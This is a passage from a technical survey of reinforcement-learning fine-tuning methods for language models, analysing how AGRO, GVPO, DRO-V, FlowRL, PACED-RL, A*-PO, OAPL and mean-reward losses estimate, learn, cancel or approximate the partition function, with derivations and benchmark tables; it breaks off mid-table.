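*VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) introduced the variance loss for variational inference, before it was used on language models. Variational inference approximates a Bayesian posterior with a distribution that is easier to handle, and *VarGrad* minimises the variance of the log ratio between the two. The residual u equals β log(π*/π_θ) + β log Z(x). Since β log Z(x) is constant for a given x, it doesn't affect the variance of u, which is therefore β² times the quantity *VarGrad* minimises, with π* as the posterior and π_θ as the approximation.

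Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply this loss to language models in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* and call the method Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO). They prove that π* is the loss's only minimum for any sampling distribution that can produce the same responses as the reference policy. The gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of log π_θ(y_i|x), where each weight is proportional to that response's residual minus the average residual of the other responses. If the responses come from the current policy, subtracting this average only reduces noise, and the expected gradient is the ordinary policy gradient of J multiplied by a constant. If they come from another distribution, subtracting the average changes the expected gradient. In a small simulation with responses sampled from the reference policy, AGRO converged to π*, but a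 policy gradient with a KL penalty did not.

Tang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With fresh samples, the on-policy version of AGRO, whose gradient has an extra term, improved test performance by 7% over the reference, compared with 4% for the other methods. With a fixed set of samples from the reference policy, AGRO reached a higher peak than the penalised policy gradient. However, the two methods did not differ significantly in a test that replaced about half of the fresh samples with earlier ones. The on-policy comparison used only two runs per method. Tang and colleagues also warn that training can still become unstable when the data are far from the current policy.

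Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GVPO++*, derive the same loss by starting from the weights on a group of responses. If those weights sum to zero, any term shared by the whole group cancels, including β log Z(x). Their method, Group Variance Policy Optimization (GVPO), gives each response the weight u_i − ū. GRPO's weights are standardised rewards, which also sum to zero but don't contain h, so GRPO has to control the distance from the reference in other ways. On five mathematics benchmarks, GVPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 35.0 to 52.0, compared with 46.7 for GRPO and 49.3 for the best of the other methods.

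Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, use the loss to separate generation from training. Several machines write responses with slightly outdated copies of the model and store them in a shared buffer, and another machine trains on samples from the buffer without waiting for new ones. Trajectory balance is an objective from GFlowNets, a family of methods for training a model to sample in proportion to a given weight. Applied to language models, it is the squared loss of the first section divided by β², with log Z(x) normally learned by a separate network. Bartoldson and colleagues replace the network with the VarGrad estimate from K responses to the prompt:

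log Ẑ(x) = (1/K) Σ_i [ r_i/β − log( π_θ(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x) ) ]

The VarGrad estimate of log Z(x) is ū/β. The sampling estimate in the previous section instead averages exp(r/β) and then takes the logarithm. At the start of training, with responses from the reference policy, the VarGrad estimate multiplied by β is their mean reward, which in the three-response example averages 0.175 instead of 0.416. A fixed constant of 0.175 would lead to the impossible targets described earlier. The VarGrad estimate's error doesn't last, because the estimate changes with the policy. As π_θ approaches π*, every term in the average approaches log Z(x), so both the error and the noise disappear. Early updates can still go in the wrong direction.

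On grade-school mathematics problems, the system raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to 54.6% in 82 minutes on four GPUs. That was nearly 50 times faster than a variant of PPO, the only baseline with comparable accuracy. The speed comes from the asynchronous design, which is possible because the loss can be used with old responses. Performance still depended on how old the responses were. For the mathematics task, Bartoldson and colleagues gave the newest samples priority 95% of the time. On a summarisation task, lowering this share from 50% to 40% reduced the win rate from 0.82 to 0.67. They also reduced the variance of the gradient by using 20 responses per prompt, while similar methods use about four.

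A softmax over the group cancels the constant by division instead of subtraction. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, compare two distributions over K sampled responses. For complete responses these are

target_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

model_i = ( π_θ(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) ) / Σ_j ( π_θ(y_j|x)/π_ref(y_j|x) )

and the loss is the cross-entropy between them. Multiplying every ratio in the group by Z(x) would leave the second line unchanged. With K = 1, both distributions put probability 1 on the only response, so the loss is again zero for every policy.

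Choi and colleagues also apply the idea to partial responses, so that training can credit individual steps. The value of an unfinished response is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions. They prove that their objective recovers these values up to a constant that doesn't affect the optimal policy. The proof uses the unnormalised weights exp(r_i/β), while their implementation divides by the group's total for stability. On a helpful-assistant task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reached an average reward of 3.37, compared with 2.56 for the version that uses only complete responses and 2.01 for GRPO. Its lead in mathematics was smaller. On one test with the Qwen model, it scored 62.5% and GRPO scored 60%. Scores on that test move in steps of 2.5 points, so the difference is one problem.

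### What relative signals lose

DPO loses the size of reward gaps. If a developer turns test results into preferences, a program that passes every test gets the same preference over one that fails a single test as over one that fails them all. Two programs with equal pass rates give no preference. REBEL and the group methods keep the size of the gaps, so DPO loses this information because it uses preferences, not because it cancels Z(x).

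Cancelling Z(x) removes information about whether a pair of responses is good or bad as a whole. Matrenok and colleagues object that a relative loss pushes the two responses in opposite directions even when both may be better than what the model currently writes, or both worse. This happens in the three-response example if the data contain only the pair B and C. Both should become more likely, since both score above 0.416. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score, or logit, for each response, and we train it with REBEL's loss in small steps from the reference. Each step raises C's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, until the gap in h reaches 0.5.

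| Response | Reference | Optimal policy | After training on the pair B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The loss is now zero, but B has become less likely when it should have become more likely, and A, the worst response, has also become more likely. DPO would stop at the same policy if its labels matched the Bradley-Terry frequencies. The pair fixes only the ratio of C to B, so a policy that gave C 6% and B 4% would fit equally well, although both are far below the optimum. With the correct constant, the single-response loss on the same two responses is zero only when B has 35% and C has 52%, which leaves 13% for A.

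Larger groups can have the same problem. Suppose a dataset contains four correct solutions to a problem that the reference policy almost never solves. All four have a reward of 1, so the variance loss is smallest when h is equal for all of them. The loss would be the same if all four were wrong. Because h is zero for all four at the start of training, the loss is already at its minimum, and the policy learns nothing from these solutions even though they should all become much more likely.

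However, adding the same amount to every reward on a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged (see the first section), so two responses that both score 0.9 are not necessarily worth reinforcing. On an easy prompt with V*(x) = 0.95, both should become less likely.

This reply is correct but answers only part of the objection. A reward level shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't matter, but one shared only by the responses in the dataset does, because it determines how much probability should move to them from all other responses. In the example, adding A to the group is enough to make π* the only solution. Matrenok and colleagues are right that a score contains more information than a difference, but a developer needs V*(x) to use it, because the score alone doesn't show how the response compares with the reference policy's other responses. Pairs and groups lose nothing important if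 they cover those other responses, and the proofs that π* is the only minimum assume they do.

Datasets with one rated response per prompt are harder to use, because they contain no reward differences between responses to the same prompt. If the reward function can score new text, the developer can sample a second response to each prompt from the reference policy and use REBEL's loss. This takes one extra generation per prompt, whereas estimating Z(x) accurately may take thousands.

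## Can the partition function be learned, or avoided by weighting examples?

If a dataset has one scored response per prompt and nobody can score new ones, the developer can't estimate V*(x) = β log Z(x) by sampling responses, or cancel it by subtracting across two responses to the same prompt. The developer can instead train another network to predict V*(x) from the prompt, or fit the policy by weighted maximum likelihood, where Z(x) only scales each prompt's contribution to the loss.

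### Fitting a policy and a value network together

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) for data such as chat logs in which users rate single answers. Their main version, DRO-V, replaces V*(x) with the output V_φ(x) of a value network with parameters φ, and minimises one loss over both networks:

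L(θ, φ) = ½ Σ_i e_i², where e_i = r_i − V_φ(x_i) − h(y_i)

As before, h(y) is β times the log-ratio of the policy under training. The gradients are

∇_φ L = −Σ_i e_i ∇_φ V_φ(x_i)

∇_θ L = −β Σ_i e_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i|x_i)

Both updates use the same error e_i. If a response scores higher than V_φ + h, a gradient step raises both the predicted value of the prompt and the probability of the response. With the policy held fixed, the best V_φ(x) is the residual from the previous section, averaged over the dataset's responses to x.

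In offline training, unlike on-policy training, the value subtracted from the reward affects which policy the training finds. Richemond and colleagues bound the damage that an error can do. Let V be a fixed and possibly wrong value, π_V the policy that best fits it, V^π the best value for that policy, and μ the distribution that produced the data. Then for every response

|log( π_V(y|x) / π*(y|x) )| ≤ (2/β) max_y |( V^π(x) − V(x) )( 1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x) )|

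A given error in the value can do more harm when the penalty is weak, because of the factor 2/β. The last bracket is zero when the data come from the fitted policy itself, and it can be very large for responses that the policy favours but the data source rarely produces.

### Why one response per prompt can be enough

If V_φ could take any value on any prompt, it could account for every reward by itself and the policy would learn nothing, as the previous section showed for a free constant. But a network has to compute its values from the text of the prompt, so it tends to give similar prompts similar values.

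Suppose three prompts are so similar that each has the responses, rewards and reference probabilities of the three-response example, with β = 0.25. The dataset contains A for the first prompt, B for the second and C for the third. If the value network outputs the same number c for all three prompts, and the policy gives the same response probabilities for each, the loss is zero only if h is −c for A, 0.5 − c for B and 1 − c for C. The probabilities then sum to one only when c = 0.416, the true V*, so one response to each of the three prompts determines V* just as three responses to one prompt would.

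This works only if both networks generalise. If the policy could fit each prompt separately, it could match many values of c by moving probability to or from responses outside the dataset. Richemond and colleagues prove that the pair π* and V* is the only minimum of the loss, but they assume that the data source covers every response the reference policy can produce. A dataset with one response per prompt doesn't meet that condition, so DRO-V depends on generalisation that the theorem doesn't describe.

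The value network can fail in two ways. If it can't distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, it predicts a value in between, and training then raises the probability of mediocre answers to easy prompts and lowers that of good answers to hard ones. If it is large and trains for long enough to memorise the prompts, it behaves like a free constant. The loss doesn't determine how to split an error between the value network and the policy, so with sparse data the split depends on architecture and learning rates.

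### What DRO-V achieved

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO-V in 2024 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers to general instructions, with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They rescaled the rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 across the dataset. They compared DRO-V with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), using Google's PaLM 2 to judge which of two answers was better.

| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
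|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

KTO needs binary labels, so a response was labelled good if its reward exceeded the average of its batch. DRO-V therefore used the full scores while KTO used only one bit of each, which may explain part of the gap. DRO-V was not compared with DPO or with regression on reward differences.

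The architecture mattered more than the learning rates. In shorter runs with the smaller model, separate networks for the policy and the value won 76.6% of comparisons with the starting model, while a single network doing both jobs won 55.5%. DRO-V therefore had to train and store a second model. Richemond and colleagues also divided the policy gradient by β, because the loss responded very differently to changes in the two networks. Letting the value network learn faster helped slightly, so memorisation was probably not a problem in these runs.

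Separate networks with one value for the whole batch, instead of one per prompt, still had a win rate of 72.1%. Most of the improvement over the starting model therefore didn't require estimating V*(x) for each prompt, at least after rescaling the rewards. The experiments also don't isolate the case of one response per prompt, because the same prompt could appear in the dataset with several responses.

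### Learned constants in on-policy training

Learned partition functions have had more attention in flow-based training, which grew out of GFlowNets. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, kept the learned network that Bartoldson and colleagues had replaced with a batch estimate. It has three layers, takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt as input, and outputs log Z_φ(x). In this section's notation the loss for one response is

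w · ( log Z_φ(x) + (1/|y|) log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r̂/β )²

Here |y| is the length of the response in tokens, and w is a capped correction for samples from a slightly older policy. The model generates eight responses to each prompt, and r̂ is a response's reward minus the mean of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation. The value of β was 1/15.

On six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL scored 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to matching the whole reward distribution, which keeps the model producing several kinds of solution.

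The learned constant probably contributed little. Standardised rewards average zero within every group, so at the start of training the best value of log Z_φ(x) is zero for every prompt, and the network has almost nothing prompt-specific to learn. Dividing by length also means that, if the loss were zero, the policy would be π_ref multiplied by exp( |y|(r̂/β − log Z_φ(x)) ). The constant therefore no longer scales all responses by the same factor unless they have equal lengths. If every response had 1,000 tokens, the fitted policy would be the optimal one for a penalty of 1/15,000, not 1/15.

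In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced FlowRL's learned log Z_φ(x) with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 36.2% on average, compared with 35.6% for FlowRL. The FlowRL scores are identical to those Zhu and colleagues had published, so the two methods were probably run by different groups, and a difference of about half a point means little. Still, if the learned value were useful, it should have clearly beaten random noise. Liu and colleagues also examined a public FlowRL training log and found gradient norms above a million in 55 of 421 steps. They attribute this to the network for log Z_φ(x) starting from random parameters, which they say can't be trained adequately in the few hundred updates of a typical run. Their own method uses an average over the sampled group instead and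 had no such steps.

Noise can replace the constant here because the responses are almost on-policy. Any number that doesn't depend on the response then changes the expected policy gradient very little, apart from the effect of unequal lengths, so a bad constant harms stability more than it changes the solution. With offline data, the same noise would move the regression targets. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against learning Z in FlowRL, but it provides little evidence about DRO-V.

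### The learned constant as a pass rate

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, found a use for the learned constant outside the loss. Their method, PACED-RL, uses it to choose which problems to train on. They keep raw rewards of 0 and 1, drop the division by length, and use as the reference the policy π_old that wrote the current batch. Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to log Z to zero gives

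β log Z(x) = p_old(x) + β KL(π_old‖π_θ)

where p_old(x) is the pass rate, the share of π_old's responses that are correct. One update barely changes the policy, so the last term is tiny (below 0.004 on average in their measurements), and β log Z_φ(x) is approximately the pass rate.

The Z in this equation is the constant that best fits the current policy. It isn't the partition function of the optimal policy. For rewards of 0 and 1, the true value is

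V*(x) = β log( 1 − p + p exp(1/β) )

where p is the pass rate of the reference policy. At β = 0.05, the setting in PACED-RL, the two are far apart:

| Pass rate p | True V*(x) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 |

The true value depends mainly on whether the reference policy can solve the problem at all, and much less on how often it does. The network instead learns the pass rate, because each round moves the reference along with the policy, so the policy never gets far enough from the reference for the KL term to matter.

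The pass rate is more useful for scheduling, because a problem that the model always or never solves gives no contrast between good and bad attempts. Before each step, Kim and colleagues run the network on all of the roughly 40,000 problems in the dataset and pick the 128 with predicted pass rates closest to 0.5. This takes 0.035 seconds of a 308-second step with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also replay correct solutions to problems on which the prediction was most wrong.

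| Method | Average score, 1.5B model | Average score, 7B model | Responses generated per step, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.1 | 37.2 | 1× |
| FlowRL | 27.1 | 36.5 | 1× |
| LILO | 31.2 | 40.1 | 4× |
| PACED-RL | 32.1 | 40.1 | 1× |

The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. LILO also selects problems of medium difficulty, but measures difficulty by generating answers to four times as many problems as it needs. PACED-RL did as well or better without the extra generation. Without replay, the smaller model's average fell to 30.2, so scheduling accounts for only part of the gain. FlowRL did worse than GRPO in both columns, contrary to Zhu and colleagues' results. However, Kim and colleagues used different base models and limited responses to 3,072 tokens instead of 8,192.

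Their checks also show that a small network can partly predict a prompt's pass rate from its text. The correlation between predicted and observed pass rates stayed above 0.5 after about 20 steps. Given two problems that differed by a small edit, one much harder than the other, the network identified the harder one 65% to 70% of the time. That is accurate enough for choosing problems, but a regression loss needs the level of the constant as well as the ranking. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in V*(x) changes every implied probability by a factor of about 7.4.

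### Weighted likelihood

The optimal policy minimises KL(π_θ‖π*), and it also minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π*‖π_θ). The first leads to on-policy training, as in *PowerFlow* (2026), where log Z(x) drops out of the gradient. The second averages over π* instead of the current policy:

KL(π*‖π_θ) = E_π*[log π*(y|x)] − E_π*[log π_θ(y|x)]

Only the last term depends on θ. Writing π* as π_ref exp(r/β)/Z turns its average into one over the reference policy's responses:

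∇_θ KL(π*‖π_θ) = −(1/Z(x)) E_π_ref[ exp(r(x,y)/β) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) ]

This is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on reference responses, with each response weighted by exp(r/β). Z(x) is a positive factor that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Dropping it gives reward-weighted regression, whose total loss is Σ_x Z(x) KL(π*‖π_θ) plus a constant. If the model is flexible enough to reach zero divergence on every prompt, the best policy is the same with or without Z(x).

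A real model has to compromise between prompts, so the missing factor matters. At β = 0.25 with rewards of 0 and 1, Z is 1.5 on a problem that the reference policy solves 1% of the time and 54 on one it solves 99% of the time. Dropping the factor gives the easy problem 35 times the influence of the hard one, although the reference policy is already almost optimal on the easy one. Advantage-weighted regression reduces this imbalance by using weights exp((r − b(x))/β), where the baseline b(x) is usually an estimate of the mean reward. With the exact mean, 1.5 and 54 become 1.5 and 1.0. Setting b(x) = V*(x) would restore the original divergence, but b(x) doesn't have to equal V*(x). An error in b(x) gives a prompt too much or too little weight, whereas the same error in the squared loss changes which policy best fits the prompt's data.

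### What weighting costs

The derivation averages over responses from π_ref. If the data come from another distribution μ, the same loss leads to a policy proportional to μ(y|x) exp(r/β), so the penalty in effect keeps the model close to whoever wrote the data. In the three-response example the difference is large:

| Response | Weight exp(r/β) | Result with data from π_ref | Result with equal numbers of A, B and C |
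|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| B | 7.4 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| C | 54.6 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

Multiplying each weight by π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x) corrects this if μ is known. The squared loss with a correct constant needs no such correction.

A few examples also dominate the training. Among 20 typical reference responses, the only C carries about half of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a response's weight, is a standard measure of how much information is lost. In the example at β = 0.25, 100 reference responses are worth about 17 equally weighted ones. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−σ²/β²) of the actual number of responses, or 1.8% at σ/β = 2 and 0.01% at σ/β = 3. The same variance that makes Z(x) hard to estimate by sampling therefore makes the gradient noisy.

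Capping the weights reduces the noise but changes the solution. In the example, a cap of 20 is equivalent to lowering C's reward from 1 to 0.75, so the fitted policy gives C a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.52.

Weighted likelihood is least suited to the dataset described at the start of this section. All the weights are positive, so training raises the probability of every response in the data, and a bad response loses probability only when better ones compete with it. If a prompt appears once, with response A, a fully flexible model learns to always write A, although A's optimal probability is 13%. The squared loss with the correct constant would give 13% from that one response. A model that can't memorise its data avoids this extreme, because responses to similar prompts compete with each other. But it also has to compromise between prompts, so it no longer meets the condition that made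 dropping Z(x) harmless.

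## What happens when an estimate or the mean reward stands in for the partition function?

Several recent methods skip the value network and compute a constant for each prompt from a few sampled rewards. Some use the sampling estimate of V*(x) = β log Z(x), and others use the mean reward. Models trained in these ways do well at mathematics and programming, even though the earlier sections showed that the sampling estimate can need an impossible number of responses and that the mean reward gives targets no policy can match. Most of this work uses rewards of 0 and 1, which make Z(x) much easier to estimate than Gaussian rewards do.

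### Pass/fail rewards

If rewards are 0 or 1 and the reference policy's pass rate on a problem is p, then, as before,

Z(x) = 1 − p + p·exp(1/β)

The sampling estimate Ẑ(x) replaces p with k/n, the share of n sampled responses that are correct. The variance of a single sample, relative to Z², is

p(1 − p)(exp(1/β) − 1)² / Z(x)²

When β is small, correct responses account for almost all of Z, and this ratio is close to (1 − p)/p, which doesn't depend on β. The number of samples needed therefore grows like 1/p. Reducing the standard deviation of log Ẑ to 0.5 takes about 36 samples when p is 10% and about 400 when p is 1%. With Gaussian rewards, the number of samples needed grows exponentially in 1/β².

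A handful of samples is still too few on a hard problem. Take p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, so that Z is about 221 and V* is 0.54. With eight samples, the possible results are:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Probability | Estimate of V* | Sum of the implied probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0 | 221 |
| 1 | 7.5% | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.86 | 0.04 |

No outcome gives a value near 0.54. If all eight fail and the developer trains on those eight, every target is zero and the policy learns nothing, although each failure should become 221 times less likely. If the dataset also contains a correct solution from another source, its target is a 22,000-fold increase in probability instead of about 100-fold. If one of the eight succeeds, the target for a correct response is only an eightfold increase.

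### A*-PO

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* introduces A*-PO, which estimates the constant before training begins. The reference policy generates N responses to each prompt, and their rewards give

V̂(x) = β₁ log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(r_i/β₁) )

Training then minimises the single-response loss from the first section, with V̂ as the constant:

loss(x,y) = ( r(x,y) − V̂(x) − β₂ log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )²

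In each round, the current policy generates one new response per prompt. This takes less time than GRPO, which needs a group of responses for each prompt, and less memory than PPO, which needs a critic.

A theorem in the same work bounds the error of V̂ for pass/fail rewards. If the reference policy solves every problem with probability at least v, the error is at most of order β/(v√N), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound requires a number of samples proportional to 1/v², which is more than the variance formula requires, but it also avoids the exponential.

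The theory uses a single β, but the experiments used two, with β₁ = 0.5 for estimating V̂ and β₂ = 0.001 in the loss, and N = 8. On a problem with a pass rate of 10%, V* is 0.25 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 0.001, so V̂ would be far from the right constant for the loss even with unlimited samples.

This does little harm because the responses come from the current policy. As with AGRO, a constant shared by all responses to a prompt then cancels out of the expected gradient, leaving the ordinary policy gradient of J at strength β₂. An appendix to the A*-PO paper derives this for log-linear policies, where each response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, but the cancellation holds for any policy, so the convergence bound for gradient descent contains neither N nor the pass rate. V̂ therefore works as a baseline that reduces noise, except that each batch is used for two gradient steps,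 and by the second the responses come from a slightly older policy.

The results on competition mathematics fit this reading. With a 3-billion-parameter model, training reward rose almost steadily as N increased from 1 to 32, but test accuracy levelled off at N = 8. Accuracy also improved as β₁ fell from infinity, where V̂ is the mean reward, towards 1/8. The trained models' final accuracies were between the reference policy's chances of solving a problem within four attempts and within eight. A constant somewhat above the reference policy's mean reward may be a better baseline simply because it better predicts the rewards that the policy earns during training.

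For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 7,500 problems, the comparison was:

| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak memory | KL from the reference | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 93% | 0.133 | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 78% | 0.172 | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 99% | 0.124 | 74.6% |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 77% | 0.078 | 76.2% |

The time for A*-PO includes generating the eight reference responses. With smaller models, its accuracy matched that of the other methods, so the main gain is speed. On long reasoning problems, where responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long, it took 49 hours, compared with 90 for GRPO and 88 for PPO, with almost the same average score. GRPO used only two responses per prompt in these runs, which is a small group for a method that scores each response relative to its group.

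The eight reference responses also show which problems are too hard. Dropping every problem on which all eight failed cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy. It also removes the prompts whose V̂ is exactly zero, and the table above shows that the estimate can be badly wrong for these.

### OAPL and old responses

The cancellation that protects A*-PO fails once the responses come from an older policy. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, nevertheless used nearly the same loss on old responses. Their method is Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy (OAPL). A copy of the model, which we can write as π_old, generates a group of responses to each prompt while the trainer updates another copy. The loss is

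Σ_i ( r_i − V̂(x) − β₂ log( π_θ(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x) ) )²

In OAPL, the copy of the model that generates responses is also the reference policy, so the rewards in the training group can be used to estimate V*. After every L gradient steps, OAPL copies the trainer's parameters to the generator and deletes the stored responses, so that each V̂ is estimated from a single policy's responses. Ritter and colleagues use neither a penalty for moving away from the original model nor importance weights, the probability ratios that usually correct for old samples.

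Ritter and colleagues compared OAPL with an importance-weighted version of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. OAPL updated its generator every 50 steps, while GRPO's generator was never more than one step behind. OAPL scored higher on all three sets of competition problems, both on one attempt and on the best of five or ten, and it stayed stable with L = 100. Entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, collapsed during training with GRPO but not with OAPL. The published scores average each run's best accuracy on the test problems, and they chose OAPL's two strengths from four combinations, so the margin may somewhat overstate OAPL's advantage.

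Their programming experiment is closer to offline training. They took a 14-billion-parameter model, generated eight responses to each prompt, removed the prompts with no correct response, and trained for 418 gradient steps without generating anything new. They then used the resulting model to generate responses to 4,000 prompts and trained on those for four passes. On 279 programming problems, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 training responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early responses count as half. The comparison favours OAPL because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and used their own measurement of DeepCoder's accuracy, which was lower than the published 60.6% that they couldn't reproduce.

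OAPL's success is harder to explain as fitting π* because it used β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.001. Suppose four of the eight responses are correct. Then V̂ is 0.62, and the target log-ratio for a correct response is 0.38/0.001, or 380. But if the true pass rate is 50%, no policy can raise the log-probability of every correct response by more than log 2, or 0.69.

Expanding the square shows what the loss does instead. Let ℓ be the log-ratio of a response. Dividing the loss by 2β₂ and dropping a constant leaves

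−( r − V̂ )·ℓ + (β₂/2)·ℓ²

At β₂ = 0.001, the quadratic term is tiny for any log-ratio that training is likely to reach. The loss therefore raises the log-probability of correct responses in proportion to 1 − V̂ and lowers that of failures in proportion to V̂. With V̂ = 0.62, these weights are 0.38 and 0.62. If Ritter and colleagues had also set β₁ to 0.001, V̂ would have been 0.9993. Correct responses would have had almost no weight, and training would have consisted almost entirely of lowering the log-probability of failures. A large β₁ keeps the increases and decreases in balance, and as β₁ grows, V̂ approaches the mean reward.

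### What the mean reward optimises

The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used the mean reward directly, according to Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. With r̄ for the mean reward of the policy that generated the responses, the loss for one response is

( r − r̄ − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) )²

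AGRO also subtracts the group's average log-ratio, so Z(x) cancels exactly. The Kimi-style loss centres only the rewards, so the choice of constant still matters.

For large β, V* is approximately the mean reward r̄ plus the variance of the rewards divided by 2β, so the mean is a good approximation when β is large compared with that variance. On a problem with a 50% pass rate, the mean is 0.5, while V* is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1.

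Xu and colleagues worked out exactly which policy minimises the loss when data are unlimited and the model can represent any distribution. Let A(y) be the reward minus whatever constant the method uses, and let ρ(y) be the new probability of a response divided by its old one. The loss would be zero if log ρ(y) equalled A(y)/β for every response. With too low a constant, the resulting probabilities would sum to more than one, so the policy has to settle for a compromise. Minimising the average squared error under the condition that the probabilities sum to one gives, for every response,

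log ρ(y) + κ ρ(y) = A(y)/β

The number κ is a Lagrange multiplier, set so that the condition holds. Each log-ratio falls short of its target by κρ(y), and the shortfall is largest for the responses whose probability grows most. In the three-response example from the first section, with β = 0.25 and r̄ = 0.175, κ is about 0.37. The log-ratio falls short of its target by 1.74 for response C but by only 0.16 for response A, which leads to the probabilities of 0.30, 0.46 and 0.24 given earlier.

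To solve for ρ, take the exponential of both sides and multiply by κ:

κρ · exp(κρ) = κ exp(A/β)

The Lambert W function is the inverse of w·exp(w), so W(z) is the number w for which w·exp(w) = z. Applying it gives

ρ(y) = W( κ exp(A(y)/β) ) / κ

For large z, W(z) grows roughly like log z, so a very high reward raises a response's probability far less than the factor exp(r/β) would.

Xu and colleagues also proved that the same policy is the exact solution of a different problem. It maximises

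E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_old) − (κβ/2) χ²(π‖π_old)

where χ²(π‖π_old) is the average of (ρ − 1)² over the old policy's responses. The mean reward thus adds a second penalty on distance, one that punishes large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. With pass/fail rewards, its coefficient κβ/2 approaches p(1 − p)/2 as β shrinks to zero. Some regularisation therefore survives even when β is negligible. The coefficient is largest at p = 0.5, but hard problems still pay the larger penalty, because a policy that always answers correctly has a χ² of (1 − p)/p. Multiplying the two gives (1 − p)²/2.

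Solving the equation numerically at β = 0.1 shows how much difference the constant makes to one round of training:

| Pass rate before | V* | Mean reward | Pass rate after, with V* | Pass rate after, with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 26% |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.10 | above 99.9% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.50 | above 99.9% | 99.7% |

Training with the mean changes the policy much less on hard problems and about as much on easy ones. The smaller change matters little if the developer can generate new responses. A second round that started from 26% would reach 95%, because the new policy becomes the reference and the mean reward rises with it. A fixed dataset doesn't allow such a second round, so the policy stays where the first round left it.

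### Why a wrong constant can train better

Given unlimited samples, the correct constant would bring the policy to π* in one round. Xu and colleagues studied each loss with only n samples per prompt and found that the loss using Ẑ has a threshold at n of about 1/p. Below this threshold, a response's target log-ratio can be wrong by as much as 1/β. Above it, the squared error is about (1 − p)/(pn). The mean-reward loss has no such threshold, because on a hard problem the mean of a few rewards between 0 and 1 can't be far from the true mean. In their simulations at β = 0.05, using the estimated partition function led to much larger errors than using the mean when both p and n were small.

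A group of eight with one correct response makes the source of the trouble visible. Take p = 0.01 and β = 0.1 again. Xu and colleagues compute the constant for each response from the others in its group, which gives these target log-ratios:

| Response | Correct target | Target with estimated Z | Target with mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Each failure | −5.4 | −8.1 | −1.4 |

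The correct response gets the same excessive target whether the loss uses the estimated constant or the mean reward. Only the targets for the failures differ, and the estimated constant strongly lowers the probability of all seven. Lowering a failure's probability doesn't determine where that probability goes, and in a neural network some of it can go to other bad text. Xu and colleagues' measurements during training agree with the table. The largest decreases in log-probability were much smaller under the mean-reward loss, and they grew as accuracy improved.

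Their training runs used about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem and rewards of −1 for a wrong response and +1 for a right one. Doubling the gap between these rewards is equivalent to halving β. The runs used each batch of responses for 16 updates. The scores below are averages over the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects for old samples at the level of whole responses.

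| Method | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3, 30B |
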